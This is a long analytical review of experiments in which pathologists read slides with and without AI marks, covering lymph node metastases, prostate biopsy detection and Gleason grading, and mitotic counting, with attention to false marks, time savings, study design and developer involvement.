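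The researchers describe the differences in accuracy as not significant, but their statistical test could not have produced a significant result. With six readers, the smallest p-value the test can produce is 0.031. The researchers made three comparisons and multiplied each p-value by three to compensate, which raises the minimum to 0.094, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even IHC, which increased average sensitivity from 89% to 95%, did not reach significance. The size of the change with the marks, half a percentage point, is better evidence that they made little difference.

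The published sensitivity figures for the Retamero study cover only the two readers who improved significantly. If the third reader did not change, the average gain for the group would be about 13 percentage points instead of 19. That would still be a large gain, but the slide set favoured difficult cases and the study had only three readers.

AI can also make pathologists more consistent. In the stomach cancer experiment, the six pathologists often reported different numbers of positive nodes for the same slide. With AI, the median variation in these counts fell to zero, so all six gave the same number on at least half of the slides. Agreement is useful when they are right, but they can also all make the same mistake.

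### The cost of false marks

Huang and colleagues found such shared mistakes on negative slides. Specificity fell from 94% without AI to 84% with it, which corresponds to a rise from 7 to 18 false-positive diagnoses in 114 readings (six pathologists each reading 19 negative slides). Sixteen of the 18 were on just three slides, where the software had highlighted a cluster of histiocytes in unusual blue fluid, an area with many small blood vessels, and a fragment of stray tissue. Five or six of the six pathologists accepted the mark on each slide. On the other 16 negative slides, they made only two false-positive diagnoses in 96 readings with AI.

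Pathologists using LYNA had dismissed every false mark, and several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differed. Stomach cancer often spreads as single cells or small clusters that resemble histiocytes, so a false mark can be more convincing. The Taiwanese software also labelled each node positive or negative, so pathologists had to overrule a stated diagnosis. Its developers lowered the threshold from their general setting of 0.4 to 0.15 for the experiment, which produced more false marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the high share of slides with small metastases made pathologists more willing to accept the AI's answer. They also argue that IHC or a look at the original tumour would have corrected the diagnoses on all three slides, which is plausible but untested.

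False marks also take time. With AI, the median reading time for a negative slide was 146 seconds if it had a false mark and 119 seconds if it did not. Negative slides took 179 seconds without AI, so in this experiment false marks reduced the time saving but did not cancel it.

The 27-second difference may overstate the delay caused by false marks, because tissue that confuses the software may also be slow for a pathologist to read. The bladder cancer experiment allows a rough check. Its model put small false marks on 4 of the 10 negative slides. With AI, one pathologist averaged 20 seconds on these four slides and about 8 on the other six, and the second averaged 15 and about 5. But both had also been slower on the same four slides without AI, the first by about 3 seconds and the second by about 51. Four slides are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show why simply comparing marked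 and unmarked slides is not enough to isolate the effect of the marks.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the software marks normal tissue. *Head to head comparison of two artificial intelligence tools* tested LYDIA and the Visiopharm tool on 1,012 slides without tumour and found substantial rates of false alerts for both. The LYDIA developers cite an average of 7.6 false alerts per slide from this comparison. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes an earlier test of the Visiopharm algorithm on breast cancer nodes, in which its specificity was 41.5%, meaning it wrongly flagged more than half of the negatives.

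If a tool marked 58.5% of negative slides and each of these took an extra 27 seconds to read, an ordinary workload with 75 negatives per 100 slides would include about 44 slides with false marks, which would add about 20 minutes. LYNA's estimated saving on the same workload was 43 minutes, so a tool that finds every metastasis could still lose much of the time it saves to false marks. This comparison combines results from different cancers and software, so it indicates only the scale of the problem.

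### Why the time savings differ

The time savings in the comparison table range from 7% for one colorectal reader to 67% for one bladder reader. Differences in unaided speed explain part of this range. Fayzullin and colleagues' two pathologists took a median of 15 and 25 seconds per slide without marks, so an overlay could not have saved them close to the 71 seconds per slide saved in the Retamero study. But the bladder cancer pathologists were even faster without AI and still cut their median times by more than half with it.

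Their speed on negative slides is the most surprising result. One of them averaged 108 seconds on these slides without AI and 9 seconds with it. On the six negative slides without false marks, the average with AI was under 5 seconds. That leaves very little time to search the tissue, so the pathologist was probably relying on the absence of marks. This caused no errors in the experiment because the model had marked tumour on every positive slide.

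The task also affects which slides the software saves time on. LYNA saved only 5 seconds on macrometastases, but the stomach cancer tool reduced the median time on them from 167 seconds to 112. Large tumours were no harder to find in the stomach cancer slides, where pathologists detected almost all of them without help, so the difference probably comes from counting the lymph nodes. A pathologist who has to count can't stop at the first tumour, so software that has already outlined and counted the nodes saves work on every slide.

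Practice could explain much of the time saved in the experiments that always put the unaided reading first. In the LYNA study, practice saved readers 23 seconds on negative slides, about 17% of the unaided time. A 17% gain from practice would account for about 9 of the 12.6 seconds saved with the Visiopharm tool and about 15 of the 29 seconds saved with LYDIA. These are rough figures, and pathologists with more experience of digital slides may gain less from practice than LYNA's readers did. The bladder cancer experiment also put the unaided reading first, but its savings are too large for practice of this size to explain.

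The measured time saving also depends on which average is used. In the Visiopharm study, the mean time fell by 23% and the median by 37%, from 30 seconds to 19. The median describes a typical slide, but the mean is more useful to a laboratory planning its workload because it reflects the total time, including the few slow slides that can dominate it. The stomach, bladder and colorectal results in the table are medians, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the rest.

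With only two or three readers, personal habits can determine the result, so the average is a poor guide to what another pathologist would gain. In the colorectal pilot, marks cut one pathologist's median time on slides with metastases from 13.5 seconds to 10 but saved little time on other slides. The other pathologist saved no time on metastases, but the median for normal nodes fell from 44 seconds to 32. Fayzullin and colleagues also cite a Swedish colorectal study in which one pathologist's median fell from 26 seconds to 14, while the other's fell only from 25 to 23.

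The time differences in the colorectal pilot were not significant for either pathologist (p = 0.23 and p = 0.17), but this does not show that the marks had no effect. Reading times varied widely between slides, and with only 15 slides in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real saving of a few seconds. The two conditions also used different slides, so the marked set could have been slightly harder, hiding a benefit, or slightly easier, producing the small savings that did appear.

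Both pathologists in the pilot liked the software and wanted to use it in their regular work. They singled out a 0.14 by 0.06 mm deposit that the AI had marked and they considered easy to miss. Fayzullin and colleagues concluded that catching such deposits matters more than speed. That may well be true, but the pathologists also found every metastasis on the slides without marks, so the pilot gives no direct evidence that the software prevents misses.

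### Developers' part in the studies

Most of these experiments come from people who built the software. Everyone who wrote the LYNA paper worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Paige states that it designed the Retamero study, and the LYDIA paper lists LYDIA's developer, DeepPath, among its affiliations. Staff of the software company aetherAI co-wrote the stomach cancer paper. All six readers in that experiment were co-authors, and four of them had helped to label lymph nodes for the project. Gorczynski and colleagues tested their own model.

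This may matter more for reading time than for other measurements. Readers can see whether a slide has marks, so researchers cannot blind them to the condition. A pathologist who expects the software to help, or who helped make it, may unintentionally work faster with it. The stomach cancer researchers told readers that their time was being recorded, but also asked them to put accuracy first. In the bladder cancer experiment, the pathologists timed themselves with a stopwatch.

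Vazzano and colleagues, all at Ohio State University, were the only group to test a product that neither they nor their employer had developed. They found a modest time saving and no gain in accuracy. Their independence may not explain why their results differed from the other groups', because their slides, reading order and range of cancers also differed. Developers also report disappointing results. Seven of the colorectal paper's authors worked for the company Medical Neuronets, and their pilot found no significant time saving.

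### What a saving would be worth

Huang and colleagues estimated how much time their tool would save in a year. Their main hospital produced 1,294 slides of stomach cancer lymph nodes in 2019. Saving 50.7 seconds per slide would free about 1,090 minutes, or 18 hours. This estimate assumes the same saving per slide as in the experiment, where only a quarter of the slides were negative. It also excludes the time needed to scan the slides and maintain the software. Eighteen hours a year is useful but would not by itself greatly change a pathology department's workload, so much of the tool's value would have to come from better detection or from other cancers with more slides.

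AI could also reduce the use of IHC. In the Visiopharm study, readers were faster with IHC than with AI, averaging 26 seconds per slide with IHC, and their average sensitivity was higher. The comparison favored IHC because readers always used it last, after practice, and the reference standard relied partly on the same stain. Even so, IHC would be hard to beat if it were free and immediate. Software that finds a metastasis on the H&E slide could avoid the cost and the wait. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases in sentinel lymph nodes* reports the hospital trial CONFIDENT-B, which measured whether it does.

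## Repeat-reading experiments on prostate biopsies

A pathologist reading a lymph node mainly has to decide whether it contains tumour, but one who finds cancer in a prostate biopsy also has to grade the cancer. Marks could help with both tasks, and researchers sometimes combine the two into a single score. Scoring them separately is better, because a study can establish the right answer much more firmly for detection than for grading.

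### Checking a detection and checking a grade

When pathologists disagree about whether a biopsy contains cancer, they can usually gather more evidence. Benign prostate glands have an outer layer of basal cells that cancerous glands lack, and immunohistochemistry (IHC) can show whether the layer is there. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (2023), researchers ran software on 7,473 biopsy cores from 423 patients. The software detected tumour on several slides where pathologists had at first missed it.

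Detection also has borderline cases, such as atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), the term pathologists use for glands that look suspicious but not abnormal enough for a definite diagnosis. The studies behind both US authorisations of prostate detection software counted ASAP as positive, so calling such a slide benign counted as a miss even though nobody had firmly diagnosed cancer.

Gleason patterns are defined by how the tissue looks, and no stain can confirm them, so the reference standard is expert opinion, and experts differ. In the same 2023 study, 11 pathologists graded two sets of biopsies, and their individual kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 on one set and from 0.64 to 0.76 on the other. The software's kappas were 0.77 and 0.72, rising to 0.90 and 0.86 on the biopsies where the pathologists had reached a consensus. Studies that leave out disputed biopsies will therefore tend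 to report higher scores for the same software.

Pathologists can also err in the same direction. The evidence review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes an experiment in which 73 pathologists and 12 trainees assigned 1,700 grades. They graded lower than the expert consensus 22.5% of the time and higher only 7.0% of the time, so a majority vote among such readers could easily be wrong.

The reader studies described here compared pathologists' grades with those of other pathologists. Researchers could instead test grades against patients' later outcomes, which grading is meant to predict.

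### Paige Prostate and the 2021 authorisation

In September 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the first software in the United States for detecting cancer on whole-slide images. It marks the single spot most likely to be cancer, or displays a message that the slide is not suspicious. It does not grade or measure the tumour. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, describes a version that does both, but the US study did not test those functions.

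The FDA's decision summary, republished by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, describes the reader study. Sixteen pathologists, 14 generalists and two specialists in urological pathology, read 527 slides, each from a different patient. Cancer was present on 171 slides, and on nearly half of these the tumour measured 0.5 mm or less. The pathologists diagnosed each slide unaided, then immediately read it again with the AI result. They had no IHC but could answer "defer" if they wanted more stains, deeper sections or a colleague's opinion.

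The analysis counted "defer" as a positive answer. On that basis, mean sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 11.4. Specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, a change small enough to be chance. The answers of the average pathologist show where the gain came from:

| Answer | 171 cancer slides, without AI → with AI | 356 benign slides, without AI → with AI |
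|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129.3 → 137.1 | 8.2 → 6.3 |
| Defer | 23.8 → 28.5 | 32.9 → 31.1 |
| No cancer | 18.0 → 5.4 | 314.9 → 318.6 |

The average pathologist changed about 13 of the 18 missed cancers to a positive answer, but four times out of five the new answer was "defer" rather than "cancer". The reported gain in sensitivity therefore came mostly from pathologists suspecting cancer rather than diagnosing it. If only "cancer" counted as positive, sensitivity would have risen from 75.6% to 80.2%. Deferring is a sensible response to a doubtful spot, and in a hospital the extra tests would probably settle most such cases. It also added little work overall, since total deferrals rose only from about 57 to 60 per 527 slides.

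The gain in sensitivity also depended heavily on two of the generalists, who improved from 73% to 97% and from 75% to 94%. They account for 37% of the group's improvement, and without them the average gain would be 5.3 points. One of them also accounts for most of the change in specificity, with an increase from 81% to 95%. The two specialists gained 0.6 and 5.3 points in sensitivity and lost a little specificity.

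As in any second read, part of the gain could come from looking again or from a careless first pass. But the pattern of changes suggests that most of it came from the software. Readers reversed about three quarters of their missed cancers while becoming newly suspicious of only 2% of the benign slides they had called correctly, which would be unlikely in an unaided second read.

Some of the changes fall outside the workflow that the FDA authorised. In that workflow, the software prompts another look only when it finds a suspicious region on a slide that the pathologist has called "no cancer" or "defer", so the answer can only become more suspicious. In the study, each pathologist also changed an average of nearly ten benign slides and 0.75 cancer slides from a positive answer to "no cancer", presumably because the software reassured them. Without these downward changes, sensitivity would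 have been 97.3% and specificity would have been 86.8%, 1.7 points lower than without AI.

The FDA expected the benefit in practice to be "substantially lower than 7.3%" per patient, because pathologists can order more tests when in doubt and because a patient often has 12 to 14 biopsies, with cancer in several of them. If three contain cancer and the pathologist has an independent 10.5% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all three is 0.105³, or about 0.1%, which leaves almost nothing for software to improve. Real misses are less independent, and a patient with a single tiny tumour could still get the full benefit. The FDA noted in its announcement that the study had not examined the effect on patients' final diagnoses.

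The decision summary also does not break down the readers' changes by whether the software was right. In a separate test on 728 slides, the software alone had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%, so it must have been wrong on some of the slides the pathologists read, but how they responded to those errors is unknown.

Readers who are already accurate have less to gain. A 2023 study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, found similarly high accuracy with and without Paige Prostate. It cites an earlier estimate that the software could cut diagnostic time by 65.5%, but that figure is a projection from comparing the software with pathologists, not a measurement of time saved by people using the marks.

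### The 2025 clearance and what followed

In January 2025 the FDA cleared Ibex Medical Analytics' Galen Second Read as substantially equivalent to Paige Prostate. Urology Times (2025) reported the following month that it was now called Ibex Prostate Detect. The software checks slides from patients whom a pathologist has already diagnosed as free of cancer, and shows a heatmap on any slide it flags.

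The reader study, also described in an FDA summary republished by Innolitics, involved 12 pathologists at four sites and 772 slides, 396 of them positive. Three pathologists read each slide with and without the software, with a two-week washout between readings. With the software, sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, while specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Both changes were statistically significant.

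The published counts exactly match a comparison in which only slides first called benign could change diagnosis. In such a comparison, sensitivity can only rise and specificity can only fall, which helps explain why the Galen study found a drop in specificity that the Paige study did not. When changes toward benign are removed from the Paige results, both tools lower specificity, by 1.7 and 3.2 points. The 2025 evidence therefore confirms that marks help pathologists find missed cancer, but shows more clearly that they also increase false alarms.

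With the software, readers recovered 41 of the 113 positive slides they had missed and wrongly changed 36 of the 1,027 benign slides they had called correctly. That is slightly more than one recovered cancer for each new false alarm, which looks favorable, but the ratio depends on how often cancer is present. About 10% of the slides first called benign in the study contained cancer. If the figure in a hospital were 1%, the same rates would recover about 4 of the 10 cancers in 1,000 such slides and turn about 35 benign slides positive. Extra stains could resolve many of those false alarms, according to the FDA summary, but would mean more laboratory work.

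The results also varied with how willing each pathologist was to accept a flag. One recovered 8 of 9 missed cancers and made 11 new false-positive diagnoses, while another recovered 10 of 13 and made 8 new false positives. Together they accounted for 18 of the 41 recoveries and 19 of the 36 new false positives. Two other pathologists together recovered none of their 11 missed cancers and added only one false positive.

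The published totals don't directly show whether readers were more likely to accept correct flags than wrong ones, but a separate test of the software alone allows a rough estimate. On slides from 347 patients first diagnosed as benign, the software flagged 81.0% of the positive slides and 8.4% of the negative ones. At those rates, it would have flagged about 92 of the cancers the readers missed and 86 of the benign slides they read correctly. Readers would then have accepted about 45% of the correct flags and 42% of the wrong ones. The two tests used different slides, so the true figures could be further apart. A breakdown by flag would still be useful, because readers may have been poor at telling correct flags from wrong ones.

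False flags are also more of a problem when each patient has many biopsies. In the test of the software alone, specificity was 91.6% per slide but only 46.9% per patient, so more than half of the patients without cancer would have at least one slide flagged for another look. The drop is about what one would expect with nine benign slides per patient, since 0.916⁹ is 0.45.

Ibex used a different figure to publicize the benefit. According to Urology Times, pathologists working without AI missed 13% of the cancers that the AI identified. That figure measures what the software could have pointed out, while the 41 recoveries (3.5% of all readings of positive slides) measure what pathologists did with its help.

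Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) lists only seven AI tools for whole-slide images authorised in the US up to 28 April 2026. Two of them, Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, detect prostate cancer. ArteraAI Prostate, authorised in July 2025, predicts benefit from hormone treatment, and the other four are older tools for scoring IHC. None of the seven marks Gleason patterns, so the US regulatory evidence on prostate overlays covers only detection.

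Clearances from August 2026 cover other functions. *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports one for AI that checks image quality, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database (2026) lists one for Proscia's slide viewer.

### Grading with coloured outlines

To study grading with AI, Bulten and colleagues recruited 11 qualified pathologists and three trainees from 12 laboratories in eight countries. All 14 had graded 100 biopsies without AI for an earlier study. At least three months later, they used AI to grade the same 100 biopsies, shuffled with 60 they had never seen. They had no time limit for each biopsy and received no feedback on their earlier grades.

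When reading with AI, readers had the colour-outlined copy of each biopsy and the software's numerical predictions. The researchers kept every selected biopsy in the experiment whether or not the software had graded it correctly.

Three specialists with more than 20 years' experience set the reference standard. They first graded the biopsies separately, with high agreement (kappa 0.925). Where they disagreed, the specialist furthest from the other two saw their grades, without names, and could reconsider. The three resolved the remaining disagreements in a meeting. The procedure was careful, but part of the final agreement came from experts moving their grades closer to their colleagues' grades.

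The main measure was a kappa with quadratic weights, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. The scale had six steps, with 0 for benign and 1 to 5 for the Grade Groups, so the kappa mixes detection with grading. Calling a benign biopsy Grade Group 1 carries the same penalty as confusing Grade Groups 1 and 2, although a false diagnosis of cancer is a very different mistake. Of the 100 repeated biopsies, 20 were benign, and a specialist had chosen these 20 to include tissue that can be mistaken for cancer.

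After this experiment, 12 of the readers graded a further 87 biopsies from Sweden, all with cancer, first without AI and then with it two weeks later. For these, the researchers compared each reader with 23 international experts. The median kappas were:

| Biopsies | Readers without AI | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 repeated | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.854 |
| 60 new | Not tested | 0.910 | 0.905 |
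| 87 external | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.748 |

The gains with AI were significant on both the repeated biopsies (p = 0.019) and the external ones (p = 0.003). The external result is clearer evidence about grading itself because every external biopsy contained cancer. Readers using AI came fairly close to the experts' average agreement with one another, which was 0.819.

However, the external reference was quite uncertain. The experts had graded photographs of selected areas in 2015, while the readers saw entire biopsies. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* defines consensus in this panel as 16 of 23 votes for the same grade, and the experts reached it in only 50 cases. In the other cases, a reader could agree with one sizeable group of leading specialists and disagree with another.

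On the repeated biopsies, ten of the 14 readers scored below the AI when reading without it, and nine of those ten improved with its help. None of the four who had outperformed the AI improved, though the largest fall for any reader was only 0.013. The biggest improvements were among readers with less than 15 years' experience. On the external biopsies, 11 of the 12 readers improved and experience made no clear difference, perhaps because these biopsies were harder for everyone.

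Nine of the 14 readers scored higher with AI, but only two expected to have done better because of it. Eleven said they had used the AI's output, and they found the coloured outlines the most useful part and the suggested Grade Group the least useful. Most also thought it had made them faster, but nobody measured their time.

The three pathologists who said they hadn't used the AI seem to have been relatively strong readers. Leaving them out lowers the group's unaided median from 0.799 to 0.754, which is possible only if at least two of them were in the upper half of the group when reading unaided. If better readers tend to ignore the software, its average effect will depend on who takes part.

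Some of the more recent studies did not test assisted reading. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), software that outlines Gleason patterns found all 109 cancers in a set of 150 slides, while the consensus of 11 unaided pathologists missed two. The pathologists never saw the outlines, so the study does not show whether the software would improve their diagnoses. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes the Articulate Pro study, which used AI assistance in working hospitals.

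### What the fixed order leaves uncontrolled

Every reader in the Bulten experiments graded without AI first, so practice could explain part of the gain, as in the lymph node experiments with a fixed order. On the main set, the two readings were at least three months apart, so grading habits could also have changed. A comparison group that graded the biopsies twice without AI would have shown how much of the improvement came from these causes.

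Bulten and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that practice played a small part. One is that readers did well on the 60 new biopsies, where they couldn't have relied on remembering particular cases. But nobody graded these biopsies without AI, so the results don't show how well a more practised reader would have done unaided. The new biopsies were also easier, at least for the software, which scored 0.905 on them and 0.854 on the repeated set.

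Another reason is that the gain remained significant after the researchers excluded the three readers who credited their improvement to practice. This is weak evidence because the readers judged the AI's effect poorly.

The external experiment is more convincing. It took place six months later, when the readers had already graded 260 biopsies in the viewer, and the unaided and aided sessions were only two weeks apart. Further practice is unlikely to have produced such a consistent improvement in so short a time. However, all the readers still did the sessions in the same order, and the researchers recommend randomising it in future.

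### Does more agreement mean more accuracy?

AI also made the readers more consistent with one another, raising the median agreement between pairs of readers on the repeated biopsies from 0.737 to 0.859. Bulten and colleagues present this as a benefit, since a patient's treatment should not depend on which pathologist reads the biopsy. Higher agreement does not by itself show that the grades are right.

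Pathologists can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose two pathologists must decide whether each of 100 cancers is Grade Group 1 or a higher grade. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree on 68 cases. If both instead adopt the answers of a model that is also right 80% of the time, they agree on all 100 cases but are still wrong on 20. With a model that is right 75% of the time, they would still agree on every case but would be wrong on 25. A second opinion would also lose its value, because the second pathologist would repeat the first one's mistakes.

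In the stomach cancer experiment, nearly all the readers converged on the model's errors by accepting the same three false marks. In the Bulten experiment, readers agreed more with the reference standard as well as with each other, which would not happen if they had merely converged on the model's errors. The published figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the increased agreement came from better grading.

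Quadratic kappa behaves much like a correlation. If readers' errors were unrelated, the agreement between two readers should be about the product of their agreements with the reference standard. That product is 0.799 × 0.799 = 0.64 without AI and 0.872 × 0.872 = 0.76 with AI. The expected rise of 0.12 matches the observed rise from 0.737 to 0.859, so better grading could account for the whole increase in agreement.

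But both with and without AI, the readers agreed by about 0.10 more than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Without AI, shared errors could have added at most 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so this excess was about 27% of the maximum. With AI, the maximum was 0.24, and the same excess was about 41% of it. On this estimate, readers made fewer or smaller errors with AI, but the remaining errors were more alike. The percentages are approximate because the calculation uses medians and treats kappa as an exact correlation.

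The readers scored higher than the software on both the repeated and the external biopsies, so they did not simply copy it. The main test biopsies came from the same Dutch hospital as the training data, so the model and the reference standard could both have reflected local grading habits. Those habits are less likely to explain agreement with an international panel on the external biopsies, which came from Sweden. Bulten and colleagues did not publish separate results for the biopsies that the software graded wrongly, where shared mistakes would be easiest to see.

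## Experiments on counting dividing cells

Software that helps count mitotic figures (dividing cells) marks individual cells, and the pathologist's count contributes to the tumour's grade. The count can be wrong because the pathologist chose a part of the tumour where few cells are dividing, missed dividing cells, or included dying or distorted cells that resemble them. An overlay can help the pathologist choose the area or identify the cells.

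### How a few cells can change a grade

Breast cancer grading adds up three scores, each from 1 to 3. One is for how well the tumour forms tubules, one for how abnormal its nuclei look, and one for the mitotic count. van Bergeijk, Stathonikos and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning supported mitoses counting on whole slide images*, used the cutoffs for an area of 2 square millimetres: up to 7 mitotic figures score 1, 8 to 12 score 2, and 13 or more score 3. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3. The effect of the count therefore depends on the other two scores:

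| Tubule score + nuclear score | Up to 7 figures | 8 to 12 figures | 13 or more figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 1 |
| 3 | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
| 4 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 2 |
| 5 | Grade 2 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
| 6 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 3 |

Suppose the first two scores add up to 5 and the counting area contains 14 mitotic figures. A pathologist who finds 11 of them and wrongly counts one other cell reports 12, which makes the tumour grade 2. If marks help the pathologist find two more, the count is 14 and the tumour is grade 3. Marks can also make the grade too high. If the area contains 12 figures and the pathologist counts them all but also accepts one false mark, the count is 13 and a grade 2 tumour is reported as grade 3. If the first two scores added up to 4 instead, both tumours would be grade 2 at any of these counts.

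In the van Bergeijk study, a pathologist assistant counted mitotic figures in 50 surgical specimens by microscope, then on screen, then on screen with AI, with at least two months between rounds. The other two scores used for grading came from the original reports, so only the count could change the grade. The grades from the two screen counts differed for 8 of the 50 tumours. Eight tumours were grade 3 by microscope, ten on screen without AI, and six on screen with AI.

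The study can't show which grades were right, and one person counting the same slide twice will get somewhat different numbers. But the AI-assisted counts were slightly low overall. The software sorted cells into two galleries, one of likely mitotic figures and one of lookalikes, and the observer could move cells between them. Van Bergeijk and colleagues suggest that the software missed some mitotic figures, or that the observer didn't check the lookalikes critically enough.

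### Marking cells in preselected fields

*Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses* (Pantanowitz, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) tested AI help with cell recognition alone. The 24 readers, half in Pittsburgh and half in Seoul, ranged from second-year residents to qualified pathologists. Each read 140 single high-power fields of breast cancer with and without AI, four weeks apart, and half began with AI. The software drew green boxes around likely mitotic figures, which the reader could accept or reject. A cell counted as a true mitotic figure if at least four of seven other pathologists had marked it.

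With AI, 21 of the 24 readers found more mitotic figures, but only 13 made fewer false calls. The published totals imply that the fields contained 382 true figures, which gives these results for an average reader:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| True figures found | 233 | 278 |
| True figures missed | 149 | 104 |
| False calls | 149 | 121 |
| Total count | 383 | 399 |

Without AI, readers missed 39% of the dividing cells, but their average total was almost exactly right because false positives made up for the misses. With AI, they recognised dividing cells better, but their average total was about 4% too high. Better recognition therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate count, and average counts alone would not have shown the improvement.

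AI could help grading most by reducing differences between readers, which overall averages hide. Without AI, second-year residents counted an average total of 315 dividing cells, and third-year residents counted 499. With AI, their averages moved closer to the true number, to 354 and 437. The fourth-year residents' average rose from 330, which was too low, to 448, which was too high.

With AI, the median time per field fell 28%, from 36 seconds to 26. Most of this saving seems to come from the six fellows (pathologists in the years just after residency), whose median fell from 44 seconds to 16. The median for the six qualified pathologists fell only from 33 seconds to 30, and the fourth-year residents were slower with AI. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how much time an experienced pathologist would save.

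Because the researchers supplied the fields, the experiment did not test whether AI helps pathologists find the right area or how much search time it saves. The software also did not have to analyse much of the slide. A model that scans a whole slide can mistake parts of ink marks, crushed tissue and skin structures for dividing cells. Pantanowitz and colleagues could not tell whether the changed counts would have altered any grades, because they had only each tumour's overall grade and not its mitotic score. Some of the authors worked for Lunit, the company that supplied the algorithm.

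### Choosing where to count

Most of the detailed evidence on choosing an area to count in comes from veterinary pathology. In *Deep learning algorithms out-perform veterinary pathologists* (Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues, 2020), eight veterinary pathologists, three of them in training, viewed 32 slides of mast cell tumours, a skin cancer of dogs. On each slide, they placed a box of 2.37 square millimetres where they would count. Two pathologists had already labelled the mitotic figures across every slide, so the researchers could look up the true count in each box, and mistakes in recognising cells did not affect the result.

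In six tumours whose busiest area reached the grading cutoff of 7 mitotic figures, at least one pathologist chose an area below the cutoff. The pathologists tended to pick areas crowded with cells, as the grading scheme recommends, but these areas did not always have the most dividing cells. On one tumour, even the best of the pathologists' eight areas held at most half as many mitotic figures as an area that an algorithm found. The best algorithm chose the busiest area of all the pathologists and algorithms on 16 of the 32 slides, and a pathologist chose a busier area than it did on only five.

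Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility*, tested two kinds of AI help, choosing the area to count and marking cells within it. Twenty-three veterinary pathologists counted mitotic figures in 50 mast cell tumours three times, first in areas they chose themselves, then in an area the AI chose, and finally in that same area with likely figures and lookalikes boxed. For 40 of the tumours, the researchers washed out the original stain and restained the same section for phosphohistone H3, a protein that marks dividing cells, which gave them a firmer reference standard than opinion alone.

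| | Own area | AI's area | AI's area, cells boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average count | 33 | 52 | 60 |
| Agreement between pathologists (1 = perfect) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| On the correct side of a cutoff of 5, all 40 tumours | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| Same, 7 tumours with true counts of 5 to 9 | 32% | 70% | 83% |
| Same, 4 tumours with true counts below 5 | 75% | 50% | 50% |

About two thirds of the improvement around the cutoff came with the AI's choice of area and one third with the boxes. The boxes mainly reduced misses, which fell by 38%, while false calls fell by 4%. In a survey afterwards, the pathologists also rated the AI's choice of area as the most helpful feature, and choosing the area as the hardest part of the job.

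The three rounds always came in the same order, with a minimum gap of only three days, so practice may explain some of the gain. The true counts also came from the AI's area in every round, so a pathologist who counted perfectly in an area with fewer dividing cells could still get a result on the wrong side of the cutoff. That is fair if the AI's area had the most dividing cells, and a further check suggests that it usually did. In 151 comparisons, a pathologist had counted more dividing cells in their own area than in the AI's, and the special stain could show which area truly had more. The AI's area had the higher true count in 146 of them.

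The results for tumours with few dividing cells are a reason for caution. Pathologists put half of their readings of these tumours above the cutoff when they counted in the area the AI chose, compared with a quarter when they chose the area themselves. The estimate is very rough because there were only four such tumours, but AI that mainly prevents misses could be expected to cause this kind of error.

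The experiment also left out the AI's worst suggestions. Bertram and colleagues excluded seven of their original 70 tumours because the software placed the counting area outside the tumour, for example over hair follicles or crushed tissue. The original reports had classed all seven as low grade. In practice, a pathologist would probably notice the error and move the counting area, but the participants couldn't, so the study doesn't show how reliably they would have corrected a bad suggestion.

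### Free choice on whole slides

In *Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* (Simmat, Guichard and colleagues, 2025), two junior pathologists scored 50 whole slides of breast cancer from a Paris-area hospital, half biopsies and half surgical specimens. The AI software highlighted the 2-square-millimetre areas with the most mitotic activity and boxed likely mitotic figures, but the pathologists could count wherever they liked. Each read half of the slides with AI and half without, then swapped the halves after several weeks. Three experts set the reference standard and met to settle the 17 slides whose mitotic scores they disagreed on.

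The share of correct scores rose from 62% to 76% for one reader and from 64% to 78% for the other, which is seven more slides each. Almost all of the gain came from tumours with many divisions:

| Correct mitotic score | Slides | Correct readings without AI | Correct readings with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 55 of 58 | 55 of 58 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

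Since 3 is the highest score, every wrong answer on the last group was too low. Without AI, the readers underscored most of these tumours, which had the most dividing cells. AI roughly halved these errors. Unlike in the dog study, it did not make readers overscore tumours with few dividing cells more often.

With AI, the readers' areas also overlapped its suggested areas more often. The share of slides with an overlap rose from 46% to 80% for one reader and from 62% to 90% for the other. The two readers' areas overlapped each other on 60% of slides with AI, up from 44% without it.

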